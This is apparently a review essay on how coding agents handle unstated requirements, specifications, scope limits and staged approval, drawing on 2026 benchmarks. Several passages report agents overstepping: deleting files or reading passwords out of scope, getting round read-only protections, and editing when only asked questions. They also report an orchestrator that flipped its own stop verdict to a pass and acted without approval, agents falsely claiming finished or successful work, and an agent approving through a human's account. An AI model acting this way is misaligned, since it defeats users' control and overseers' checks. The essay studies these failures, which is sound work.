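Agents often have no one to ask, and *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined where they go wrong when that happens. The researchers took 163 real changes to open-source projects and reconstructed what each request had left unsaid, an average of 4.5 points per task. One request was about a program that removed spaces when importing tab-separated files. It left out that the import of comma-separated files had to stay the same.

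Three agents, each tested with six models, completed 31.5% of the tasks on average. An AI judge assigned each failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning the change or writing the code. For most combinations of agent and model, failures most often began with misunderstanding the requirements, and these failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs.

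The method is biased towards that result. If an agent misunderstood a requirement and also wrote faulty code, the failure counts only as a requirements failure, even if the code would have failed anyway. The researchers also worked out the unstated requirements while looking at the developers' finished change, and some of these may have been one developer's choice among several reasonable ones. Still, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 failures, and the result is consistent with the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's 49% and 75%.

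Users could prevent some of these failures by writing better, though not necessarily longer, requests. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening messages from the SWE-chat sessions. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem or the desired feature, sometimes with incidental details such as a link or a date. The researchers then wrote several versions of 381 benchmark tasks, varying what the request contained and how formally it was written.

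When Kim and colleagues removed the description of the desired behaviour from bug-fix requests, four models solved 8 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and the drop was significant for each model. Removing the steps for reproducing the bug or the details of the user's computer made no measurable difference on average. Removing the user's motivation from requests for new features lowered the share of tasks solved by 3.4 points, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models. Switching from the formal style of a bug report to a casual one had no significant effect.

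So if the shop owner reports that "the reminders aren't working", he should add that a customer whose parcel hasn't come by the promised day should get one email. If he is asking for reminders for the first time, he should mention the angry phone calls, because they are why he wants the feature and would show an agent that a parcel stuck in a depot matters.

The researchers varied tone and sentence type but kept the technical content the same. They didn't test what happens when a word like "late" has two meanings, so their results don't show that wording is unimportant. They also tested none of the strongest models, and they gave each agent a single message and no chance to ask questions.

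An agent that can ask needs to choose its questions well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions often didn't improve the result and sometimes made it worse. A model trained to ask relevant questions that a user could answer performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In the Ambig-SWE tests, the Claude Sonnet models read the code before asking and got about as much information as models that asked more. DeepSeek-V2 wasted turns asking about details of the code that the person reporting a problem probably wouldn't know.

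### All at once or bit by bit

Li and colleagues found that two models did worse when they could ask questions during coding as well as before it. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26% of the jobs instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Both also understood the requirements less well at the end.

The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers. The agents may also have started coding too soon because they knew they could ask later. The result doesn't mean that an agent should ask before looking at anything. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the HiL-Bench queries when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. In SWE-Clar too, agents could inspect the files before and between questions.

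But real clients don't reveal all their requirements at the start. In the Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest later. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving an agent the same final requirements, using 61 tasks and 12 models.

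- With all requirements at once, the agents completed 40.3% of the tasks.
- With requirements in stages, they completed 51.6%.
- With stages and reports of what still failed, they completed 64.1%.

The client did different work in this benchmark than in SWE-Clar, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In SWE-Clar the agent had to think of the questions, while here the client brought up each requirement without being asked, and only after checking that the program didn't already meet it. A staged request therefore also told the agent what was missing. Some of the gain may also come from extra effort, because the staged runs gave the agent several working sessions instead of one. Adding corrections raised the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 47%.

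Corrections also worked less reliably than the 64.1% suggests. After an agent failed a stage and received a failure report, it got everything right within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. When the researchers later rechecked requirements that had been working, 11.4% failed. In about three quarters of the runs that ended in failure, the agent had never properly tested the program as a user would. For example, it would test an internal function while the part users reached still behaved as before.

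This benchmark added requirements but never withdrew any. It doesn't cover cases where the developer has to remove a working feature, such as when the shop owner decides he no longer wants reminders for parcels with the carrier.

*SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) models its client on a common type of developer in the SWE-chat logs, who writes short messages, inspects the code and adds one requirement after another. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% of 75 tasks when it had the full requirements and 26.7% when this client revealed them gradually. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. About a third of the causes of failure were requirements that the agent had been given and then forgotten, and about 14% were misinterpretations and bad assumptions. Keeping a running list of the client's requests might therefore prevent more failures than asking better questions.

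### How far the results apply to real clients

The simulated clients are nearly always patient, available and honest. Vijayvargiya and colleagues admit that theirs may be more cooperative than real users. To see how much this matters, Raghavendra and colleagues repeated their test with a neutral client who handed over requirements more readily. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral client and 22.7% with the demanding one, a difference of five tasks out of 75. It completed 50.7% when given the full requirements. Impatience seems to be a minor problem compared with the difficulty of collecting requirements through conversation.

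A bigger problem is that the clients in SWE-Clar have the requirements hidden from the agent in writing. The shop owner may never have thought about the customers who opted out. If an agent asks him about them, he will have to make up his mind, and he may change it next week. If it doesn't ask, there is no list of requirements that would reveal the omission.

Even a client with the full list makes mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a model checked the simulated client's 4,418 replies and sent back 561 for revision. Slightly more than half of those, or about 7% of all replies, were wrong. The client corrected most of them before the agent saw them. Real clients have no such checker, so an agent could build the wrong thing because it correctly followed a wrong answer.

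The agents in SWE-Clar also had explicit instructions to ask about anything unclear, while Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns in the SWE-chat sessions. So the 62% is an estimate of what asking can achieve, and a user who types a request and waits will probably get less. The user can add an instruction to ask first, but some models may ignore it, as Qwen 3 Coder did.

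None of these benchmarks tested human developers on the same tasks under the same conditions. The Upwork freelancers did the original jobs, but they could talk to their clients throughout and didn't have to pass hidden tests. So we don't know whether a good freelancer who had to ask everything in advance would have beaten GPT-6 Astra's 67%.

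## Specifications, acceptance examples and scope limits in agent work

Even when an agent asks good questions, the answers in an ordinary chat are lost when the session ends, so colleagues can't review them and the next agent starts without them. Developers have therefore returned to older practices, such as writing a specification first, agreeing on examples, limiting the scope of the work and approving it in stages. The evidence on how well these practices work with agents is new and mostly limited.

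### Writing the specification first

In spec-driven development, a coding agent works from a written and approved specification instead of from chat messages alone. With GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, the developer works through three documents. The first describes what the software should do, the second describes how to build it, and the third lists the tasks. For the shop, the first might contain the requirement "If a parcel hasn't arrived by the delivery date shown at checkout, the customer gets one email." The second would name the database column that holds the date, and the third might begin with "Keep a record of sent emails."

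The agent usually drafts these documents from a short prompt and the developer corrects them, so the specification also serves as the agent's restatement of the request. Developers no longer have to do much of the writing that used to discourage many teams.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, compares the tool makers' advice with what developers do. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories. Nearly a fifth of those repositories came from one automatic app generator, and others contained homework or brief experiments, so the main analysis covers 266 active and popular repositories.

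Most tool makers want the specification to cover only what to build and leave the "how" to the other documents, but developers often ignore this. Based on an AI model's judgments of 1,000 of the files, an estimated 77.6% contain implementation detail, and three quarters of those name particulars such as functions, data structures or library versions. Developers said in interviews that they added such detail when they didn't trust the agent with a task, or when it couldn't know something, such as how the company's internal systems connect. But renaming a function can then make the specification wrong even though the software behaves as before.

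Developers also use specifications selectively. About 82% of the files describe new features, and many interviewees skipped the process for bugs and small changes. That saves time, but a quick fix can change what the software does without anybody updating the specification.

### What developers gain and what they pay

Most interviewees said that working from a specification made agents more reliable. They spent less time debugging and could give agents larger tasks. Some also found drafting useful in itself, because the agent's draft showed them how the agent had understood the request and what they still had to decide. Specifications also improved shared understanding in the few organisations where developers and other staff exchanged them. One product owner told a developer, "Now I see what my developers are doing."

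But the interviewees could not separate these benefits from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that runs with specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

Nobody in this literature has tested the practice properly. Agarwal and colleagues can report only associations, and their interviewees volunteered to discuss specifications, so they probably like them more than most developers do. The other studies they found include a study of four projects, a study of a course with 14 students, and two studies in which people evaluated their own systems. In the SWE-Clar benchmark, agents passed far more jobs when they had complete requirements, but reviewers had already checked those requirements. Requirements that an agent drafts from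 a shop owner's two sentences may be wrong or incomplete.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a good experiment in which three groups of developers would work on the same tasks. The first group would write a specification and give it to the agent, the second would write one but keep it from the agent, and the third would work without one. If the second group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from thinking the problem through, as Berry and Wing suspected of specifications and prototypes in 1984, and a developer could get it from any practice that made her plan first.

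### When the specification and the code disagree

Suppose a specification says that a login session expires after 30 minutes, but the program allows 60. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The agent may have departed from the specification while building, which is implementation drift, or the developers may have changed the limit later and forgotten to update the specification, which is spec decay. An automatic comparison can detect the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong. The comparison can also fail, as it did for one interviewee whose checking command worked about half the time.

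The repositories can't show how common decay is. Although 81.5% of the specification files have only one recorded commit, they weren't necessarily neglected. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, files every finished change as a separate record that nobody needs to update. It also moves those records to a new folder, and the researchers' data omit a file's history from before a move.

An outdated document can do harm because agents may follow it instead of the code. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment with 320 agent runs, in which agents without a corrective instruction followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. If the shop owner drops reminders for parcels with the carrier and nobody updates the specification, the next agent might restore them.

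A specification can reveal a misreading only if somebody reads it carefully. Most of the tool users interviewed read specifications only partly or asked other agents to review them. On GitHub, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specification files, though colleagues may have discussed the files elsewhere. An unread specification may contain the same misreading as the agent's code and tests.

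Agarwal and colleagues noticed that most interviewees who themselves set the acceptance criteria or checked the agent's tests did not complain about verification. They suggest that a developer with limited time should spend it on those tasks rather than on reading every line of code. This advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is only an association.

### Choosing between programs by example

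Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out another weakness of a specification in ordinary prose, which is that a computer can't run it against the code. A computer can run an example, however. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) developed and tested TiCoder, a system that uses examples to find out what a user meant.

Lahiri illustrates it with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the answer could be [2] or [2, 2], depending on whether duplicates count. TiCoder handles the request like this:

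1. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the candidates. If p candidates pass and f fail, the test scores min(p, f)/max(p, f), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all of them agree.
4. It shows the user the highest-ranked test and asks whether the expected output is right.
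5. It discards every candidate that contradicts the answer, and asks again if necessary.
6. It returns the approved tests and the remaining programs.

Suppose four of ten candidate programs keep duplicates and six remove them. A test with [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] scores 0, because all ten programs return [2, 3]. A test that expects [2, 2] from the lists with duplicates scores 4/6, or 0.67, so TiCoder asks the user about that test. If she says no, TiCoder discards the four programs that keep duplicates, without her having to read any code or think of duplicates herself.

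Her "no" doesn't establish the right output, though, so a program that returned a different wrong list would survive. In a second version of TiCoder, the user supplies the output herself, which removes those programs too.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions of TiCoder with 15 people. Each person did three short tasks, one with each version and one without questions. For each task, the researchers mixed one correct program with four faulty ones written by a model. TiCoder users answered two questions and then judged the remaining programs.

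| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the programs correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both drops in mental load. The 64% and the differences in time could be due to chance.

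One task shows why supplying an output may be harder than approving one. The program had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard the correct program. However, people who only had to answer yes or no might also have accepted 3 if the model had suggested it.

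The study is small, dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 to write the programs. Lahiri describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but at least nine of them came from universities. The researchers made sure that the tests would expose one or two faulty programs. Participants therefore benefited from well-chosen examples that real users may not get, as did those who received example tables in Ricca and colleagues' experiments.

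Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two sets of programming problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, GPT-4-32k's first program was right 67% of the time without questions and 82% after one yes-or-no question. Adding one of the problem's tests to the prompt instead raised it to 78%. A user who already has a good example in mind can therefore get most of the gain by typing it in. The average gain in the abstract, about 46 percentage points within five questions, looks too high, because the detailed results average 33.5 points even for the version in which the user corrects the output.

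Related research has moved from single examples to general rules that a computer can check. Lahiri mentions that rules written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. But rules can also be wrong. Expert reviewers rated one for the shared-elements problem as strong, though it required only that every returned element appear in both lists and that none appear twice. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that rule, a flaw the experts missed but an automatic check found.

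Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*. They built a prototype in which up to four models draft acceptance criteria side by side, and a person then selects, edits and approves them. Abbasi and colleagues do not claim that this makes the criteria more accurate. Lahiri still relies on the 15-person study for evidence that answering questions about examples helps people.

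TiCoder is hard to use on larger programs because writing many versions of each one is expensive. A more basic limit is that it finds an ambiguity only when the candidate programs disagree. If every candidate takes "late" to mean unshipped, they will all treat the parcel stuck in a depot the same way, and TiCoder won't ask about it. Programs written by a single model probably share even more mistakes than the ones Knight and Leveson's students wrote.

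### Stating what is out of scope

An approved example shows what the software should do, but rarely prevents an agent from doing more. The obvious remedy is to write down the limits of the task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this with 76 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised and what was out of scope. They then counted the runs in which Claude Code did anything outside that scope.

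| Model running in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The difference was statistically significant for all three models. Nothing else in the request changed, so the statement is the likely cause, but its usual effect may be much smaller. Qu and colleagues picked these tasks by hand for a pilot study and describe the differences as an upper bound. When they also varied the writing style, the files and other details, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. A repeat of the MiniMax test without the statement gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

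The program around the model made a larger difference. On the full set of 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which is more likely to ask before continuing. OpenHands completed at least as many tasks as Claude Code, so its caution doesn't seem to have done much harm. But Qu and colleagues ran the agents with the permission gate disabled, and a Claude Code user who has to approve risky actions would probably see fewer out-of-scope actions.

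The test covered actions such as deleting the wrong file or reading stored passwords. It did not measure whether agents added unrequested features, so it is evidence only by analogy that scope statements prevent gold plating. An agent that leaves unlisted files alone may well also obey an instruction such as "no dashboard", but that would need testing.

Agents also break written limits fairly often, as in the session logs. Abdo and Brom mention the ANCHOR benchmark, in which the best system complied with 70.1% of individual constraints, but all scored constraints were met in only 19.0% of tasks.

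A strict limit can also exclude useful work, such as the opt-out check, so the shop's developer could ask the agent to list any additions it considers necessary and wait for an answer before making them.

### Asked to improve code that is already good

Some requests, such as "Clean this up", have no clear end and could take five minutes or five weeks. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether agents would decide for themselves that they had done enough.

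The researchers gave five models, running in Codex or Claude Code, 60 Java programs that already seemed clean. Fifty were textbook algorithms and ten were student projects that had received high grades. For each program, a simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to improve. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three turns on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until around the tenth. Before their first stop, the models had changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. The first round improved the code by standard measures, so the original code was not quite as clean as the researchers assumed, and one round of edits was reasonable. Later rounds improved it little further and mostly added functions and classes.

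An agent that stopped could start editing again. Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on the algorithms but also did the most editing afterwards, amounting to another 6.7 times the original code. Jiang and colleagues also report that agents sometimes wrote that nothing was left to do and edited the code in the same turn. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it made that claim.

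That last result is shaky. The researchers found the statements with a keyword search and judged a match correct if the agent had left the code unchanged. If the agent had edited the code, they counted the match as a search error in one calculation and as the agent contradicting its own statement in another. Some matches may have been remarks such as "this part is already fine" before an edit elsewhere.

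The user asked for every round, so this isn't gold plating in the usual sense either. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding user, and few real people would ask ten times. The result still matters to anyone who can't judge the code, such as the shop owner. If he keeps asking an agent whether it can improve the program, the agent will probably find something to change, and he will have more code to maintain. He would do better to say in advance what should improve and by how much.

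### Questions taken as orders

In one of the logged sessions, an agent treated a question about a landscape slide as an order to change the format. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, November 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake.

A continuation audit begins with a real session, in this case from SWE-chat. The researchers cut it off partway, and one AI model then plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's commands. The agent under test carries on as if the session were still going, and a judge model examines only what the agent does after the cut. The aim is to avoid artificial scenarios that a capable agent would recognise as a test. This seems to have worked, because a model that compared transcripts rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals.

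In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied that the change was fully feasible and that it had already made it.

A human reviewer checked ten of the judge's verdicts and agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the reviewer didn't consider a real problem. Lim and Neo adjusted for how they had picked the ten cases and estimated the judge's precision at 55% by the reviewer's standard. At that rate, only about 17 of Kimi's 31 sessions might count as real problems, though ten cases are too few to be confident.

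Users sometimes ask a question when they want a change. Someone who asks "Why is this page so slow?" often hopes for a faster page. The safest response is usually to answer the question, suggest a change and wait for a reply.

Lim and Neo did not test an instruction to do that, but they did test a written rule in another scenario, where the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Without a rule, the models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took it for a fault. With a rule against editing such files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. How far a developer can rely on a written rule therefore depends on the model.

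### Approval in stages, with a check on the files

Agents sometimes break written rules, so developers also need a way to notice when they do. Abdo and Brom designed a workflow for Claude Code in which the user approves in turn a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. A main agent, the orchestrator, then gives each task to a separate agent, along with a list of the files that agent may change.

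Before the work starts, the orchestrator lists the size and modification time of every file in the project folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new list and compares the two. If a file has changed but was not declared in any of the completed tasks, the orchestrator should stop and consult the user.

The check resembles traceability, but it connects tasks to files instead of requirements to code. It could catch the shop's dashboard if an agent put it in a new file, but not if the agent added it to a file the task was allowed to change. The check also can't detect anything outside the project folder.

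Abdo and Brom used the workflow for nine features in seven projects. Five of these "features" were books, a research dossier or a research paper rather than software. The orchestrator ran 247 checks, flagged 11 and stopped the work because of the check in four. Most of the flagged changes were harmless:

- Software that synchronised files with the cloud caused six.
- Three came from changes the orchestrator made outside any task, mostly because Abdo and Brom had asked for them partway through.
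- A command for verifying the work caused one.
- The last came from an agent that ran an extra check of its own and left temporary files behind.

So the agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their files. But there were more than 11 undeclared changes, because Abdo and Brom found others in checks that the orchestrator had passed. They gave examples but no count, since it was often debatable whether a change they had authorised was undeclared.

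The serious weakness is that the orchestrator manages the work, runs the check and decides what the result means. In one project it recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry survived, but the orchestrator continued with the next block anyway. At other times it deleted files without asking, or made a new starting list that included the undeclared changes. When it had to decide whether a rule applied, it mostly chose to continue.

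Requiring the user's approval didn't always prevent unwanted work either. The orchestrator once asked whether to keep the figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied vaguely, and the orchestrator took this as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved these tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator had edited the tasks and sent them out without asking Abdo and Brom, who later had to order it to undo the replacement.

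The reviewing agent had noticed the problem but had no power to stop the work. It was also not always independent, since 39 of the 81 review requests that survive in the transcripts included remarks by the orchestrator, such as claims to have fixed earlier faults.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself. They had no comparison projects without the checks, so they can't tell how many unwanted changes the workflow prevented. The failures they report are easier to believe, because the logs and transcripts record them and the researchers had little reason to invent faults in their own design.

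They suggest that an ordinary program should make the comparison and block the next task until a person decides. The program could also compare the contents of files instead of their modification times, which would remove some of the false alarms caused by the synchronisation software. They have not tested this, but it is consistent with a study of scientific software that they cite. In that study, one agent made 67 attempts when the limit of 30 was stated only in the prompt. When a program enforced the limits, an author agent and a reviewer agent finished about as many files as a larger team of agents, at a third of the cost per file.

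The program would also have to check that a person gave the approval. Abdo and Brom mention a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under that rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

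## Arguments over how far the human precedent applies

Most of what researchers know about misunderstood requirements comes from projects in which people wrote the code. Developers who give coding agents specifications and worked examples assume that agents go wrong in similar ways. There are good reasons to think so, but agents also differ from human developers in ways that could make an old practice pointless or more useful than before.

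### The gap is in the request

Many misunderstandings begin before anyone builds anything. The request "Send customers a reminder when their order is late" has two meanings whether a programmer or a language model reads it, and neither can learn from it that some customers have opted out. Zave and Jackson do not mention the builder when they explain how a program can meet its specification and still fail the client.

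Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) go further in *The Specification Paradox*, arguing that the more capable agents become, the more a project depends on a good specification. They start from Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental complexity, which comes from the tools, and essential complexity, which comes from the problem. An agent removes much of the accidental complexity by writing the reminder program in minutes, but somebody still has to decide whether opted-out customers should hear about their own parcels. Deciding what to build therefore becomes the harder task.

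That may be partly because, if agents stop making programming mistakes, requirements problems will make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if they are no more frequent than before. Sirqueira and Faciroli offer no data on whether the dependence really grows as models improve. In the SWE-Clar benchmark, missing requirements hurt the stronger of two models only slightly more than the weaker one, and the difference is too small to show a trend.

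Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, expect a return to more planning. Agile methods reduced written requirements to short user stories and relied on skilled developers to fill in the details. Breaux and Singhal think agents need more of those details in writing. Their first reason is that implementation is becoming much cheaper. That could just as well be a reason to plan less, since people used to plan carefully because changes were expensive. Their second reason is that developers see less of the code when an agent writes it. This reason is better, because developers then have fewer chances to notice that the agent has misread a requirement.

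### Additions without pride

This argument covers only faults that start with the client's words, whereas gold plating starts with the builder. The best experiments on gold plating suggest that people keep unneeded features partly because they feel the features are theirs, and there is no good reason to assume that a model feels this way about its code.

Models show a bias with an effect similar to pride. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate code as more correct and less risky when they have just written it than when they see the same code in a new conversation. But telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to cause the bias, so "pride" is a poor name for it. The finding also concerns how models judge code, not why they add to it.

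Training is a more likely cause of the additions. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points to training methods that end up rewarding longer answers, though the studies it cites did not look at code quality. Jiang and colleagues blame over-compliance, a tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to want. In their refactoring test, agents sometimes deleted code they had added a few turns earlier or restored code they had deleted, which doesn't look like attachment to their own work.

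The best reply is that a remedy can work whatever the motive. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models add backups, checks and safeguards that a task doesn't need, which is close to gold plating. They wrote 200 pairs of tasks, with the two versions in each pair differing in a single fact that made such work unnecessary. Even when that fact was present, eight models did the unnecessary work in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Twenty developers rated a sample of successful runs and would have accepted without changes 38% of those with unnecessary work and 78% of the others.

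When the request specified how much checking was enough, the share of runs that went beyond that amount fell from 78.5% to 26.4%, though some of the extra checking may have been reasonable when there was no limit. But when the task showed that someone or something else was responsible for a check, such as an automatic system that runs the tests, the rate barely changed, from 21.8% to 20.9%. Human colleagues can usually divide work this way. The comparison between these two results isn't quite fair, because the limits were in the user's message while most of the facts about responsibility were in the project's files, where an agent could more easily overlook them.

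### Build first, correct later

A human team that misunderstands a request can lose weeks, and much of requirements engineering exists to prevent that. But an agent can rebuild a small program in minutes, so the shop owner might reasonably prefer to look at the result and explain that by "late" he meant delivered late, rather than answer ten questions about the word first.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection a formal basis. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean. For each question it could ask, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how good the result would be. It also estimates the value of acting at once and, if the user can respond, of receiving a correction. It asks only if asking has the higher estimated value after subtracting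 a penalty for the effort of reading and answering the question.

In a test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than competing methods. However, the simulated user knew the intended meaning and corrected any answer that missed it, whereas the shop owner may look at a working program and notice nothing wrong. The researchers also tested REVOIR on household tasks, but not on code.

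Corrections may also take more work when they arrive late. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), information about the goal helped agents only during roughly the first 10% of their work, while missing input data still helped until about halfway. The agents that Li and colleagues tested also did worse when they could keep asking questions during coding, but they kept the code they had already written. If code takes little effort to produce, an owner could have the agent discard it and start again from a corrected request, which this comparison doesn't cover.

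### What a misreading costs

A rough calculation shows when building first makes sense. Let p be the chance that the builder misreads the request, d the chance that review catches the misreading, r the hours of rework if it does, and L the hours lost if the wrong program ships. If the builder asks nothing, the expected loss is:

p[d·r + (1 − d)·L]

As an illustration, suppose that the builder misreads one request in five (p = 0.2) and that a shipped mistake costs 100 hours.

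| Builder | Chance that review catches it | Rework if caught | Expected rework | Expected loss from shipped mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 90% | 40 hours | 7.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Agent | 90% | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Human team, weaker review | 50% | 40 hours | 4.0 hours | 10.0 hours | 14.0 hours |
| Agent, weaker review | 50% | 0.5 hours | 0.05 hours | 10.0 hours | 10.05 hours |

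The agent saves nearly all of the rework, but shipped mistakes do as much damage as before. If faster building leads to weaker review, the advantage can disappear. Once the share of mistakes caught in review (d) falls to about 54%, the agent loses as much as the human team with good review.

Suppose a question takes 15 minutes of the client's time and asking prevents half of the misreadings. With good review, it's worth asking the human team's client up to 18 questions, but the agent's client only up to four. With the weaker review, it's worth asking the agent's client up to 20. For a page that the client will look at straight away, L might be only one hour. The agent's expected loss is then under seven minutes, so even one question would take more time than it could save. "Build first" is therefore good advice for small, visible things like pagination, but not for a rule about which customers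 get an email.

Once code is quick to write, detection matters far more than rework. For the agent with good review, eliminating rework time would save about five minutes per request, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would save an hour.

d may fall just as r does. Sirqueira and Faciroli warn that fluent, tidy code makes developers less critical, and Breaux and Singhal cite research showing that people trust text more when it is easy to read, whether or not it is correct. An agent's own report may not help much. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working with business software almost always reported success, even when it had got the task wrong.

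### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a misreading is either caught and fixed with one correction or shipped, but corrections can go wrong too. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "clarification spiral", in which users reject a result and explain what they meant, but new misunderstandings appear. Each round adds rework and another review, and the formula doesn't count review time.

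It also leaves out harm that happens before the review. If an agent tests the reminder program on the real customer list, customers who opted out will get emails while the agent is still working, and no rework, however easy, can recall them.

A question interrupts the person and causes delay, in addition to the time it takes to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts all three separately. In its model, several agents share one person, and each can ask, search the records or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can reply while it does that work. But every question also holds up the other agents' questions, so an agent that considers only its own task can't tell when it is best to ask.

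Searching saves the person's time, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the shop's records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

The model treats every answer as correct, which is generous, because users can't realistically answer every question, as *Asking What Matters* points out.

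### What a colleague knows

The calculation also gives the human team and the agent the same chance of misreading a request. The agent's chance may be higher, because a developer who has worked with the shop for years knows things that nobody wrote down. Breaux and Singhal argue that a model's training data is therefore unlikely to include such knowledge, and that models are more likely to make things up about subjects the data barely covers.

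Agents also get little help noticing the gap. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, the software immediately rejected a wrong field name, but usually gave no warning when the agent broke a business rule. In one case the agent decided, without evidence, that damaged LED boards had to be stored in a fridge, and wrote working code on that basis.

The difference is easy to exaggerate, because a newly hired developer doesn't know the team's habits either, and models can draw on many published rules that few programmers have heard of. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted errors in functions from specialised fields and had four AI reviewers check each function five times. Three of the four caught an error in the formula for checking a ship's registration number every time. But Claude never caught a function that swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft,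 and confidently defended the swapped values as the official rule.

The obvious remedy is to write such rules down. In one of Zietsman's earlier tests, the comments in the code had accidentally included the rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. But Breaux and Singhal cite a study in which unnecessary requirements in an agent's instruction file made the agent succeed less often, so a team should write down only the rules that matter for the task.

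### A second reader from the same model

If detection matters most, a second agent could check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students often did. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with 48 programs written by various agents. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

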